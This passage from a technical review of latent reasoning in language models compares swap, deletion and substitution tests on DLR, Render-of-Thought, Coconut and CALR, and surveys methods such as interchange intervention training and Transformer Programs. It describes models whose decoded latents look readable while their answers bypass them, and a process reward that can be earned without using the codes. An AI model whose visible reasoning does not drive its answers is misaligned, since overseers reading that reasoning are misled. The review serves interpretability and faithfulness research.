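| Latents deleted | 51% | 1% |
| Own latents, question hidden | 1% | 2% |

DLR behaves like version B of the adding model. The content interventions did not lower its accuracy, and the interface interventions lowered it by an average of 1.5 percentage points. Render-of-Thought behaves like version C. The content interventions lowered its accuracy by an average of 0.5 points, and the interface interventions lowered it by an average of 42 points.

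Changes that cancel out would not show in average accuracy, so Wei and colleagues also counted how often a swap left the answer the same, whether right or wrong. The answer stayed the same 93% of the time for DLR and 98% for Render-of-Thought. About 21 of DLR's 300 answers changed, so the codes had some influence on it, but the changes did not reduce the number it got right.

Hiding the question shows that DLR can't answer from its codes alone, but the codes may still contain the necessary information. DLR was always given the question during training, so it was never trained to answer without it. A decoder given only the codes recovered 53% of the arithmetic steps in the reference solutions. A step counted only if the decoder's text had the right numbers, operation and result, so "adding 4 to 24 gives 28" would match "4 + 24 = 28", but mentioning 28 would not. When Wei and colleagues compared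 the same text with solutions to other problems, only 13% of the steps matched. For Render-of-Thought, both figures were 1%.

They interpret Render-of-Thought's vectors as interchangeable control signals that trigger an answer but contain no reasoning about the problem. The model may instead calculate at the vectors' positions, as other models do with filler tokens. A constant sequence would still provide positions for the calculation, while random vectors might disrupt it. Copying the keys and values from those positions to another problem would help distinguish these explanations.

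Wei and colleagues also measured how much attention the answer gave to each source and how sensitive it was to small changes. For sensitivity, they took the gradient of the answer loss ℓ with respect to the latent vectors z and the question's vectors e_x, then compared their sizes:

g = ‖∂ℓ/∂z‖ / ‖∂ℓ/∂e_x‖

| | DLR | Render-of-Thought |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the question | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Attention to the latents | 0.05 | 0.33 |
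| Gradient ratio g | 0.13 | 1.12 |

These figures fit the conclusion that DLR answers mainly from the question, but they are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because a question has many more tokens than DLR has codes. If the question has 60 tokens, each receives an average attention of 0.012, not much more than the 0.008 that each of six codes receives. In Render-of-Thought, a third of the answers' attention went to the latents, and the answers were slightly more sensitive to the latents than to the question. Yet 98% of the answers stayed the same when the latents came from another problem. High attention and large gradients are therefore not evidence that a model uses the information about the problem in its latents.

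### Limits of the DLR result

Wei and colleagues trained their own copy of DLR, which may differ from the original. The original paper reports 48.0% accuracy at this stage of training. The copy scored 53% on the 300 problems and 44.0% in a separate test on the full set. A random sample of 300 would rarely be nine points easier than the full set, so the test conditions probably differed too.

They also gave the answering part six "pooled" codes for every problem, although DLR normally writes a varying number. They don't explain the pooling. If it damaged the codes, they might have been of little use to the model in this test. But accuracy with the pooled codes was no lower than the original paper reports, so either the pooling did little damage or the damage didn't affect accuracy.

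With 300 problems, the test also can't measure small effects precisely. The difference between 53% and 51% is only six problems. The codes might make a modest contribution overall, or a large one on a few difficult problems.

The largest gap is that nobody appears to have run the tests on DLR after reinforcement learning. This stage rewards correct answers and made DLR much more accurate, so it might have strengthened the connection between codes and answers, or it might have improved the direct route from the question and left the codes unused. Since Wei and colleagues were promoting a competing system, a replication by researchers with no stake in either would also be valuable.

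### Why unused codes might still improve accuracy

After supervised training, DLR was nearly twice as accurate on GSM8K-Aug as models trained to answer directly. Such a large improvement is strange, given that DLR's codes have almost no effect on the answer. No experiment has established the cause, so the explanations here are inferences.

The most likely explanation is that learning to write the codes improves the rest of the model. To predict the codes of a rationale, the model has to compute something about the intermediate steps. It uses the same weights to produce the answer, so it may become better at solving problems even if it doesn't use the codes when it answers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's results on logic problems suggest a similar effect, since the advantage of latent reasoning there apparently came from the training data.

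Training on rationales doesn't always help, however. The iCoT method trains a model to do its verbal reasoning internally. When Wei and colleagues compared methods using the language model Qwen3-4B, iCoT scored 13.5% on GSM8K-Aug, while direct training scored 27.4%. If DLR's codes improve the model through training, the way the model learns them must matter.

The codes might also give the model extra positions in which to calculate. This can't explain much of the improvement, because accuracy stayed at 51% when Wei and colleagues removed those positions. Some of the improvement could come from differences in training, since DLR has an alignment stage that direct training lacks.

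One could test the training explanation by training a model to write its answer before the codes. In an ordinary language model, later tokens can't affect the answer, so any improvement would have to come from training. Without such a comparison, higher accuracy is weak evidence that a model reasons through its tokens.

### Studies of other continuous latents

Most other interventions have been on continuous vectors, and the results depend on the task and training. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, tested Coconut on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They swapped either the five latent vectors or the verbal reasoning between questions:

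| Model | Coconut accuracy | Coconut answers changed | Verbal accuracy | Verbal answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 60.9% → 61.0% | 17.9% | 62.8% → 43.4% | 52.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 39.7% → 40.6% | 7.8% | 75.2% → 25.3% | 73.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.3% → 69.9% | 11.4% | 75.2% → 37.3% | 62.3% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 74.4% → 71.0% | 23.1% | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.9% |

The verbal results show that swapping can have a large effect when a model uses its reasoning. Two of the models fell to about 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options. Some of this drop may have come from models copying an answer from the swapped rationale, since a rationale for another question may explicitly name a wrong option. The latents had much less influence, though up to 23% of answers still changed.

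The study's main weakness is that Zhang and colleagues trained the models to use latents on ProntoQA, a set of artificial logic problems. Many MMLU questions depend on factual knowledge, so the models may never have learned to use their latents for them. Coconut may still use its latents on the kind of problem it was trained on. The CODI model that solved short arithmetic problems did use the values in its latents.

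The visual models did little better than Coconut. When Li and colleagues gave Monet the same vector at every latent position for every question, its accuracy rose by 0.5 percentage points on one benchmark and fell by 1.0 and 0.7 on two others. They also asked Monet 30 new questions about details that its latents should have captured. It answered 76.67% correctly with the original images, but with only the latents it did worse than models that guessed from the question text.

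Viveiros and colleagues tested whether the models ignored their latents only because the latents were poor. They supplied "oracle" latents, computed from the correct intermediate images, but these barely improved accuracy. In most of the training data, the intermediate image was a crop of the original, so it contained no new information.

To check this explanation, they trained another of the models, LanteRn, on images with the relevant region masked. The model could then see that region only through the oracle latents. This made a clear difference:

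| Latents supplied | Trained on original images | Trained on masked images |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 79% | 75% |
| From part of an unrelated image | 78% | 61% |
| Random noise | 79% | 59% |
| All zeros | 80% | 59% |

The experiment also checks the method. If the replacements had not lowered accuracy in any model, the tests might have been too weak to detect reliance on the tokens.

In a more realistic version, the model saw a Tetris-like shape before and after a rotation and had to apply the same rotation to another shape. The intermediate image demonstrated the rotation. With oracle latents, the model chose the right shape out of four 86% of the time, and replacing those latents with uninformative ones reduced this to between 25% and 30%. With latents it generated itself, it scored only 33%, about the same as a model trained with meaningless pause tokens. The model had learned to use informative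 latents (listening, in Lowe and colleagues' terms) but could not produce them (signaling).

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, reach a more favourable conclusion about continuous latents. Their first author also led the work on DLR. They studied Coconut-style models and recorded how often an intervention changed the answer, along with the change in the log-probability of the target answer:

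| Intervention | Answers changed | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all latent vectors | 10.7% | −0.15 |
| Keep only the first | 8.7% | −0.12 |
| Rotate an early vector towards the answer | 21.5% | +0.85 |
| Adjust an early vector by one gradient step | 24.1% | +1.02 |
| Use another problem's latents | 2.5% | −0.05 |
| Use another problem's verbal reasoning | 95.0% | −4.51 |

The edits show that early latents can influence the answer. Chang and colleagues also develop edits of this kind that improve accuracy without further training, which is useful even if the latents contain little reasoning. But a gradient step towards the right answer follows the direction that raises its probability fastest, so it could have a large effect even if the model's ordinary latents made no difference.

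Judging by the other rows, the ordinary latents seem to have mattered much less. Removing them all left 89.3% of answers unchanged, and replacing them with another problem's latents left 97.5% unchanged. Chang and colleagues nevertheless describe this swap as transferring a reasoning plan, citing a directional score of 48.3%, compared with 30.0% for verbal reasoning. If the score is the share of cases that moved towards the other problem's answer, we would expect random movement to score about 50%.

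In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) intervene on one latent step at a time in Coconut and CODI. They treat each step as a variable in a causal model to trace how changing it affects later steps. This could reveal steps that matter only through their effect on later steps, like the second block in CALR.

### The tests on Abstract Chain-of-Thought

Ramji and colleagues used reordering and truncation to test their abstract tokens. They let Qwen3-8B write its string, changed the string, and then had the model continue with its response. On MATH-500, the results were:

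| Training | Original reasoning | Reordered | First 32 tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract tokens, warm-up only | 87.4% | 83.2% | 83.8% |
| Abstract tokens, warm-up and reinforcement learning | 90.6% | 82.8% | 84.6% |
| Verbal reasoning, supervised | 89.8% | 81.8% | 82.8% |
| Verbal reasoning, supervised and reinforcement learning | 92.6% | 81.6% | 80.8% |

Randomly reordering the final model's tokens lowered its MATH-500 score by 7.8 points, or 39 of the 500 problems, far more than DLR lost under any change to its codes. The model also lost 6.0 points on AlpacaEval and 8.7 on HotpotQA, so the string affects its answers. But it still solved more than 80% of the MATH-500 problems with its tokens in random order, so on most problems it either didn't need the order or could compensate for losing it. It could have compensated in the ordinary text it writes after the string.

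Ramji and colleagues consider the drop compelling evidence that the model has learned to combine its tokens into meaningful sequences. They also note that reordering did more damage after reinforcement learning, which had trained the model to find strings that lead to good responses. Both observations fit their account, but they also fit a simpler one. Because reinforcement learning trains the model on its own strings, any unfamiliar order might disrupt it more afterwards, even if the original order meant nothing.

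The comparison with verbal reasoning does not resolve this, because the two percentages reflect different amounts of disruption. Ramji and colleagues shuffled whole lines of the verbal rationales, which left each line readable, but shuffled individual tokens in the abstract strings.

Truncation had a milder effect. The final model scored 87.1% with at most 64 tokens, 86.4% with 48 and 84.6% with 32. The later tokens evidently help on some problems, but truncation removes both their identities and the hidden states at their positions, so the same decline could occur if the tokens were filler that allowed the model to do more computation.

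The experiments with different vocabulary sizes come closer to separating these possibilities, because a model with only one abstract token can vary only the length of its string. Performance on all three benchmarks improved as the vocabulary grew, then levelled off or declined slightly. On HotpotQA, it rose almost steadily up to 64 tokens and then fell. Without the warm-up, the models performed worse than the original model at every vocabulary size.

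The improvement from a larger vocabulary is some evidence that the abstract tokens' identities matter, because it should not have occurred if the tokens were just identical placeholders. But different tokens could be useful even if the choice between them conveyed nothing about the problem. For example, they might help the model keep track of its position in the string or assign different calculations to different places. A fixed string of varied tokens would provide the same benefit.

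One test would replace the model's tokens with a fixed sequence of varied tokens, the same for every problem. If the trained model did as well with this sequence as with its own, the benefit would not depend on which tokens it generates. Another test would swap in the tokens the model generated for a different problem. This would be more informative than reordering, because it would keep the tokens' natural order and change only the problem they came from. Ramji and colleagues report neither test, nor do they report deleting the tokens or replacing them with random vectors, so it remains unclear how much of the model's performance depends on what its tokens convey about the problem.

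## Training a model so that its answer depends on readable tokens

A swap test can show that a model's answer doesn't depend on its tokens, but only training or the network's design can make it depend on them. Researchers have tried hiding the question from the part of the network that answers, rewarding codes that translate well, and including the swap in training. Others have built networks in which every route to the answer is visible.

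### Why ordinary training allows unused tokens

Wei and colleagues write the usual training objective as a sum of two terms. Take a question x with a reference rationale c and a correct answer y, and let G(x) be the latents that the model writes. Training minimises the average of

L = −log p(y | x, G(x)) + λ · L_repr(G(x), c)

The first term is the answer loss, which is low when the answering part of the model gives the correct answer a high probability. That part receives both the question and the latents. The second term, weighted by λ, is the representation loss, which is low when the latents contain the reference rationale, for example when a decoder can rebuild its text from them.

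A model can satisfy each term separately. The representation loss depends only on the latents and the rationale, so it has no influence on what the answering part does with them. The answer loss depends only on whether the answer is right. Both can be low when the answering part gives the same output for any latents the model might write:

p(y | x, z) = p(y | x, z′) for all z and z′

A model that answers from the question alone meets this condition. So does a model like Render-of-Thought, which needs latents to be present but whose answer depends little on which problem they came from.

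Versions A and B of the adding model write the same symbols and totals, so they have the same loss, and the loss doesn't favor the version that uses its symbol. The outcome then depends on which solution is easier to learn. If a model writes its own latents from the start of training, answering from the question is probably easier to learn, because the early latents are close to meaningless. This can't explain DLR, which learned to answer after reading the codes of correct rationales. Perhaps the words of the question were easier to use than the new codes for a model already trained on text.

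The argument shows only that training allows a model to bypass its tokens. The CODI model that used the values in its latents could also see the question, so a model that could use a bypass does not always do so. A model may also have to use its tokens if the problem needs more consecutive steps than its layers can perform in one pass.

### Hiding the question

Wei and colleagues designed CALR so that, during training, a model that can't see the question has to answer from the latents.

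As in DLR, they first render each reference rationale as an image and encode it with DeepSeek-OCR2, which gives 256 vectors. A small network, the resampler, compresses these into 32 continuous latents, from which the DeepSeek-OCR2 decoder must be able to rebuild the text. Next, they train a "reader", a language model with a small set of adjustable weights, to produce both the answer and the rationale from the 32 latents alone. They then freeze the reader.

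Only now does the main model learn to write latents z = G(x) from the question. Its loss is

L = −log p_R(y | z) − η log p_R(c | z) − λ log p_D(c | z)

where p_R is the reader's probability, p_D is the decoder's, and η and λ are weights. The first term rewards latents from which the reader can get the answer, and the others reward latents that contain the rationale. The question affects the loss only through z. A reader that ignored z would give the same answer to every question, so the loss would be high. And because the reader and decoder are frozen, the main model has to write latents that they can already interpret.

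The main model first learns to write all 32 latents at once, then to write them in four blocks of eight, each building on the previous ones. In the second stage, training hides the question half the time for every block after the first, so the model has to carry what it needs forward in its latents.

CALR has two versions. In the decoupled version, the frozen reader also gives the final answer at inference, so information from the question can reach the answer only through the latents. In the unified version, the main model gives the answer and can see the question. To discourage the model from relying on the question, training replaces the question with a blank marker, every time at first and 30% of the time later. Training also keeps the frozen reader's loss.

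Wei and colleagues tested how much each part of the training contributed to the unified version's accuracy on GSM8K-Aug:

| How the model writes its latents | Frozen reader's loss | Question masking | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | No | No | 39.7% |
| All at once | Yes | No | 46.8% |
| All at once | Yes | Yes | 52.2% |
| In blocks | First stage only | Not in second stage | 53.7% |
| In blocks | First stage only | Yes | 56.3% |
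| In blocks | Both stages | Yes | 63.8% |

Both remedies improved accuracy, but the table doesn't show which of them makes the answer depend on the latents. Finding out would require swap tests on the reduced versions, for which Wei and colleagues report only accuracy.

They did run the tests on the full unified version, with the same 300 problems they had used for DLR:

| What the answering part receives | Accuracy |
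|---|---|
| The question and its own latents | 64.3% |
| The question and another problem's latents | 1.4% |
| The question and one constant sequence | 1.1% |
| The question and random vectors | 1.7% |
| The question only | 0.8% |
| Its own latents only | 61.9% |

After a swap, only 1.3% of answers stayed the same, compared with 93% for DLR. The model depends so heavily on its latents that it seems it can no longer answer from the question alone, which a model trained to answer directly can do about 26% of the time.

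The latents are also fairly readable. A decoder that wasn't given the question recovered 74% of the current problem's intermediate values, while the same decoded text matched only 7% of another problem's values. But the model was trained using this decoder's loss, so it had learned to produce latents that this decoder could read. A probe or decoder not used in training would be a more independent check.

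These two results could hold even if the answer didn't depend on the intermediate values. A rationale usually ends with the answer, so the latents contain it too, and the answering part might just copy it. Swapping the latents would then change the answer even if the earlier steps had no effect. Wei and colleagues' other experiments suggest that the steps matter, at least for some problems. When they replaced the earlier blocks with another problem's while the model wrote the later ones, accuracy fell from 63.8% to 45.4%. Replacing them with zeros reduced it to 38.7%. A model that had only learned to write its latents all at once stayed at about 51% in both tests. The substitution test described earlier, in which 75–80% of answers changed to the predicted value, also suggests that the model uses an intermediate result.

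Still, more than half of the correct answers stayed correct without the earlier blocks. In use, the model has access to the question while it writes every block, so it can compute a later result directly, without using an earlier one. CALR largely prevents the answer from drawing directly on the question, but the later latents can still do so.

CALR's latents are continuous, so none of this shows that the same training would work with discrete tokens. Its 32 latents have 1,280 numbers each, or about 655,000 bits in total at 16 bits per number, while DLR's average string of codes can carry 86 bits. CALR's training also sends gradients through the latents, and a discrete choice would block those gradients unless the training used a workaround such as the straight-through estimator.

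A model that had to answer from discrete codes could put the answer in one code and fill the rest with a plausible rationale. An answer below 1,000 takes only 10 bits, and a single code from a codebook of 10,000 can carry 13. The answer would then depend on the codes even though the model didn't need the steps they described.

### Rewarding the decoded text

DLR's reinforcement learning includes a reward for codes that translate into helpful text. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* gives the total reward for each attempt at a problem as

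r = R_ans + 0.25 R_proc + 0.1 R_fmt

R_ans rewards a correct answer, and R_fmt rewards the right format. For R_proc, the process reward, the text decoder translates the attempt's codes, and a frozen evaluator, such as the original language model before any DLR training, receives the question and the translation. The attempt earns R_proc if the evaluator answers correctly.

By rewarding the translation, the process reward added 3.7 percentage points to DLR's accuracy on GSM8K-Aug and 2.1 on GSM-Hard, but it made almost no difference on two easier benchmarks. The improvement could have come through either the codes or the direct route from the question.

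The formula itself does not require the answer to use the codes. If each component is either 0 or 1 and the format is right, the possible rewards are:

| | Helpful translation | Misleading translation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1.35 | 1.10 |
| Wrong answer | 0.35 | 0.10 |

The reward scores the codes and the answer separately and adds the results, so a model can earn the full 1.35 by writing codes that translate well while computing its answer from the question rather than from the codes. The two-term objective has the same gap.

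The process reward is also a weak check on the translation, because the evaluator is given the question. GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, so the reward affects training only when the translation changes whether the evaluator gets the answer right. If the evaluator can solve the problem without help and no translation misleads it, every attempt earns R_proc and the reward cancels out. Withholding the question would make the check stricter, since the translation would then need to contain the right numbers and steps. The model could still answer without using its codes, and the decoder's own loss can't prevent this, because a stop-gradient keeps that loss from reaching the language model.

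### Training on interventions

A reward could close this gap by depending on what happens when the codes change. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) developed a training method of this kind, interchange intervention training (IIT), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. IIT computes a loss from interchange interventions, which researchers otherwise use to test finished networks.

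Someone first writes a causal model, a small program C with named intermediate variables, and decides which part of the network N should hold each variable V. Training then performs the same interchange intervention on both, running each on a base input b with V taken from a source input s. The loss measures how far the network's output is from the program's:

L_INT = Σ Loss(C(b; V from s), N(b; V from s))

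The sum covers pairs of inputs. With 3, 4, 5 as the base and 6, 3, 1 as the source, the addition program gives 14. Version B would still answer 12, so its loss would remain high even though its symbols and ordinary answers were all correct. Unlike the two-term objective, this loss distinguishes version A from version B. Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero over all pairs of inputs, the program is a causal abstraction of the network.

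They illustrate the method with a tiny network that decides whether two inputs are both true. With true as 1 and false as 0, its two hidden units are

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

and it outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. This gives the right answer for all four inputs. The program says that h₁ should represent the first input and h₂ the second. But if we take h₁ from the input (true, false) and h₂ from (false, true), the sum is only 0.95, so the network outputs "false" when the program says "true". The network had been relying on the small contribution that each input makes to the other's unit. It agreed with the program in 81.25% of interventions, and a single training update raised this to 100% without changing any of its ordinary answers.

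Geiger and colleagues also tested IIT on three larger tasks. In one, the network sees a grid of four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three it should report. A 5, for example, means it should report the bottom-left digit. The other two tasks were following instructions in a grid world and judging how the meanings of two sentences relate. The researchers report that IIT did best on all three, both in accuracy on unfamiliar combinations and in how closely the network matched the program under intervention.

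Among other methods, it outperformed multi-task training, in which a network learns its main task while also learning to predict the program's variables from its hidden states. Like the representation loss, multi-task training requires the variables to be present but does not require them to affect the output. The comparison therefore supports training on interventions directly, although the networks tested were quite unlike a language model that writes latent tokens.

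IIT seems well suited to discrete tokens in that training can copy a token from one problem to another and teach the answering part of the model to follow it, without needing a gradient through the choice of token. Supplying the program is harder. A single formula is enough for addition, but each word problem in a set may need a different sequence of operations. Written solutions could provide these sequences, and the calculation that Wei and colleagues used to get the expected answers in their substitution test could also produce training targets.

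The result also depends on which part of the network the researchers assign to each variable. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses IIT to predict blood glucose in people with type 1 diabetes, notes that different mappings between program and network can give different results. *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training* (2022) applies the method to language models, on tasks such as reversing or unscrambling the letters of a word. Letters are natural variables for these tasks, but the right intermediate variables for open-ended reasoning are much less obvious.

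A model trained on swaps will tend to pass a swap test, so the test needs pairs of problems that were not in the training data. Otherwise the model might pass because it learned the right responses to particular combinations.

### Networks that convert to code

Training can encourage a model to use its symbols, but researchers still have to check that it does. Friedman and colleagues' *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) instead restricts a transformer so tightly that researchers can convert the trained network into a Python program. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) points out that this reverses earlier work with RASP and Tracr, which turned human-written programs into transformers.

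The first restriction divides the residual stream, where the outputs of different layers normally mix, into separate variables, each with its own entries in the vector. With m variables of k possible values each, a Transformer Program's residual stream has m × k entries, all zero except for a single 1 per variable. Each component reads a fixed set of variables and writes its result to a new one, so outputs never overwrite or mix with each other. Ten variables with 16 values each can carry at most 40 bits per token position.

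The second restriction limits what each component can do. A categorical attention head uses a learned rule to select one earlier or later position and copies a variable from it. A numerical head adds up values from all the positions that match its rule, so it can count. An MLP acts as a lookup table that maps a few variables at one position to a category.

During training, the network selects which variables each component reads and what its rules are, using the Gumbel-softmax method.

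If version A of the adding model were a Transformer Program, attention would first bring the digits together, and the rest of the code would amount to two lines:

s = table_1[x, y]
answer = table_2[s, z]

In version B, the second line would be

answer = table_3[x, y, z]

and anyone reading the program would see that the answer doesn't use s. The direct route from the input still exists in a Transformer Program, because later components can read the original variables. But the code lists every variable that each component reads, so no bypass is hidden.

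A reader of the code has to work out from the table what the values mean. For example, a variable might take the value 7 whenever the partial sum is 3. This is easy with 100 entries, but a table over two variables with 10,000 values each would have 100 million. This helps explain why Friedman and colleagues worked with small problems, such as a simple in-context learning task, sorting short lists and classifying short texts. Their method also requires training a restricted network from the start, so it can't convert an existing language model into code.

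The extracted program may still differ from the network that researchers trained. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) points out that an attention head can use a mixture of variables when the temperature is high, while the extracted program can use only one. The paper therefore separately evaluates the network with blended choices, the network with discrete choices, and the Python program. High accuracy in the network with blended choices doesn't guarantee that the program gives the same answers.

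Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, extend the general approach with an architecture called the Discrete Transformer. They extract programs by testing hypotheses about what each part does and fitting formulas to it. This lets them handle tasks whose continuous intermediate values don't fit easily into a lookup table. On discrete tasks, they report performance comparable to MIPS, an earlier method for extracting programs from recurrent networks. Like the original Transformer Programs, these models solve algorithmic tasks and don't reason in natural language.

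### Keeping the symbols' meanings fixed

Making an answer depend on symbols can conflict with keeping their meanings stable. If gradients from the answer reach the symbols, training may change what the symbols represent in order to improve the answer. *Write-Protected Discrete Bottlenecks for Language-Grounded World Models* (Fang, 2026) argues for blocking such gradients altogether.

Fang studied simulated agents that look at coloured objects and learn their names. A network turns each view into a continuous vector z of 32 numbers, and a bottleneck assigns that vector one of 64 symbols. When the training signal from the names updated a Gumbel-softmax bottleneck, the bottleneck typically ended up using only about two symbols. Several standard remedies kept between 4 and 17 symbols in use, but the agent then identified objects at most 9.2% of the time, compared with 2.8% by chance.

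Fang's solution is to choose symbols with a fixed random rule and block all gradients from language. A table records how often each symbol occurs with each name, and the agent names an object by looking up the most common name for its symbol. Accuracy was 79% to 100% across the main experiments. The bottleneck never collapsed in 32 runs, although Fang counted a run as collapsed only if two or fewer symbols remained.

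The "write protection" in the title stops language from changing the symbols, but the rest of the model can still bypass them. The naming table uses the symbols, which have names people can read. The parts that predict what the agent will see next and reconstruct the scene use the continuous vector z instead, so the agent's predictions about the world don't depend on the symbols.

Fang also concludes that language gradients cannot safely enter any discrete symbol layer. This goes well beyond the evidence, which comes from six versions of one bottleneck in a toy environment, with a scripted teacher whose labels were right 70% of the time. Tamkin and colleagues trained their codes partly with a language-modelling loss, and many of those codes still acquired clear meanings.

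CALR handles the conflict differently. Gradients from the answer reach the latents only through a reader and a decoder that are already frozen. Training can therefore change which latents the model writes for a question, but not how the reader or the decoder interprets them. This avoids the drift that can make the translations of DLR's codes outdated.

### Accuracy and assurance

CALR's dependence on its latents did not come at the expense of accuracy compared with other latent methods. With Qwen3-VL-4B, the results were:

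| Method | GSM8K-Aug | GSM-Hard | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 26.2% | 9.5% | 70.0% |
| DLR, with reinforcement learning | 63.3% | 18.3% | 72.7% |
| CALR, decoupled | 62.1% | 16.1% | 76.6% |
| CALR, unified | 63.8% | 16.8% | 77.4% |
| Verbal reasoning, supervised | 81.2% | 53.4% | 84.3% |

The decoupled version provides more assurance than the unified one because its reader never receives the question, which rules out a direct route from question to answer. Ruling out that route reduces accuracy only slightly on problems like those in GSM8K-Aug, where the decoupled version scores 1.7 points lower.

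Both versions score well below verbal reasoning, but compression into 32 latents doesn't seem to be the main reason. The frozen reader answered 98.9% of problems correctly from the full encoding of the reference rationale and 96.7% from the 32 latents made from it. The reader answered only 62.5% correctly from latents that the model wrote itself. Most of the errors therefore arise when the model tries to work out the solution and write it as latents.

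Discrete bottlenecks can have greater drawbacks, as the one in Tamkin and colleagues' finite state machine network did. Transformer Programs show most completely how an answer was produced, but they only work for tasks small enough to fit their restrictions.

Forcing a model's answer to depend on its latents also doesn't guarantee that the decoded text shows everything the latents contain. In decoupled CALR, the reader gets all its information about a problem through the latents, but the decoded text leaves out about a quarter of the intermediate values. The reader may therefore be using information that a person can't see in the text.
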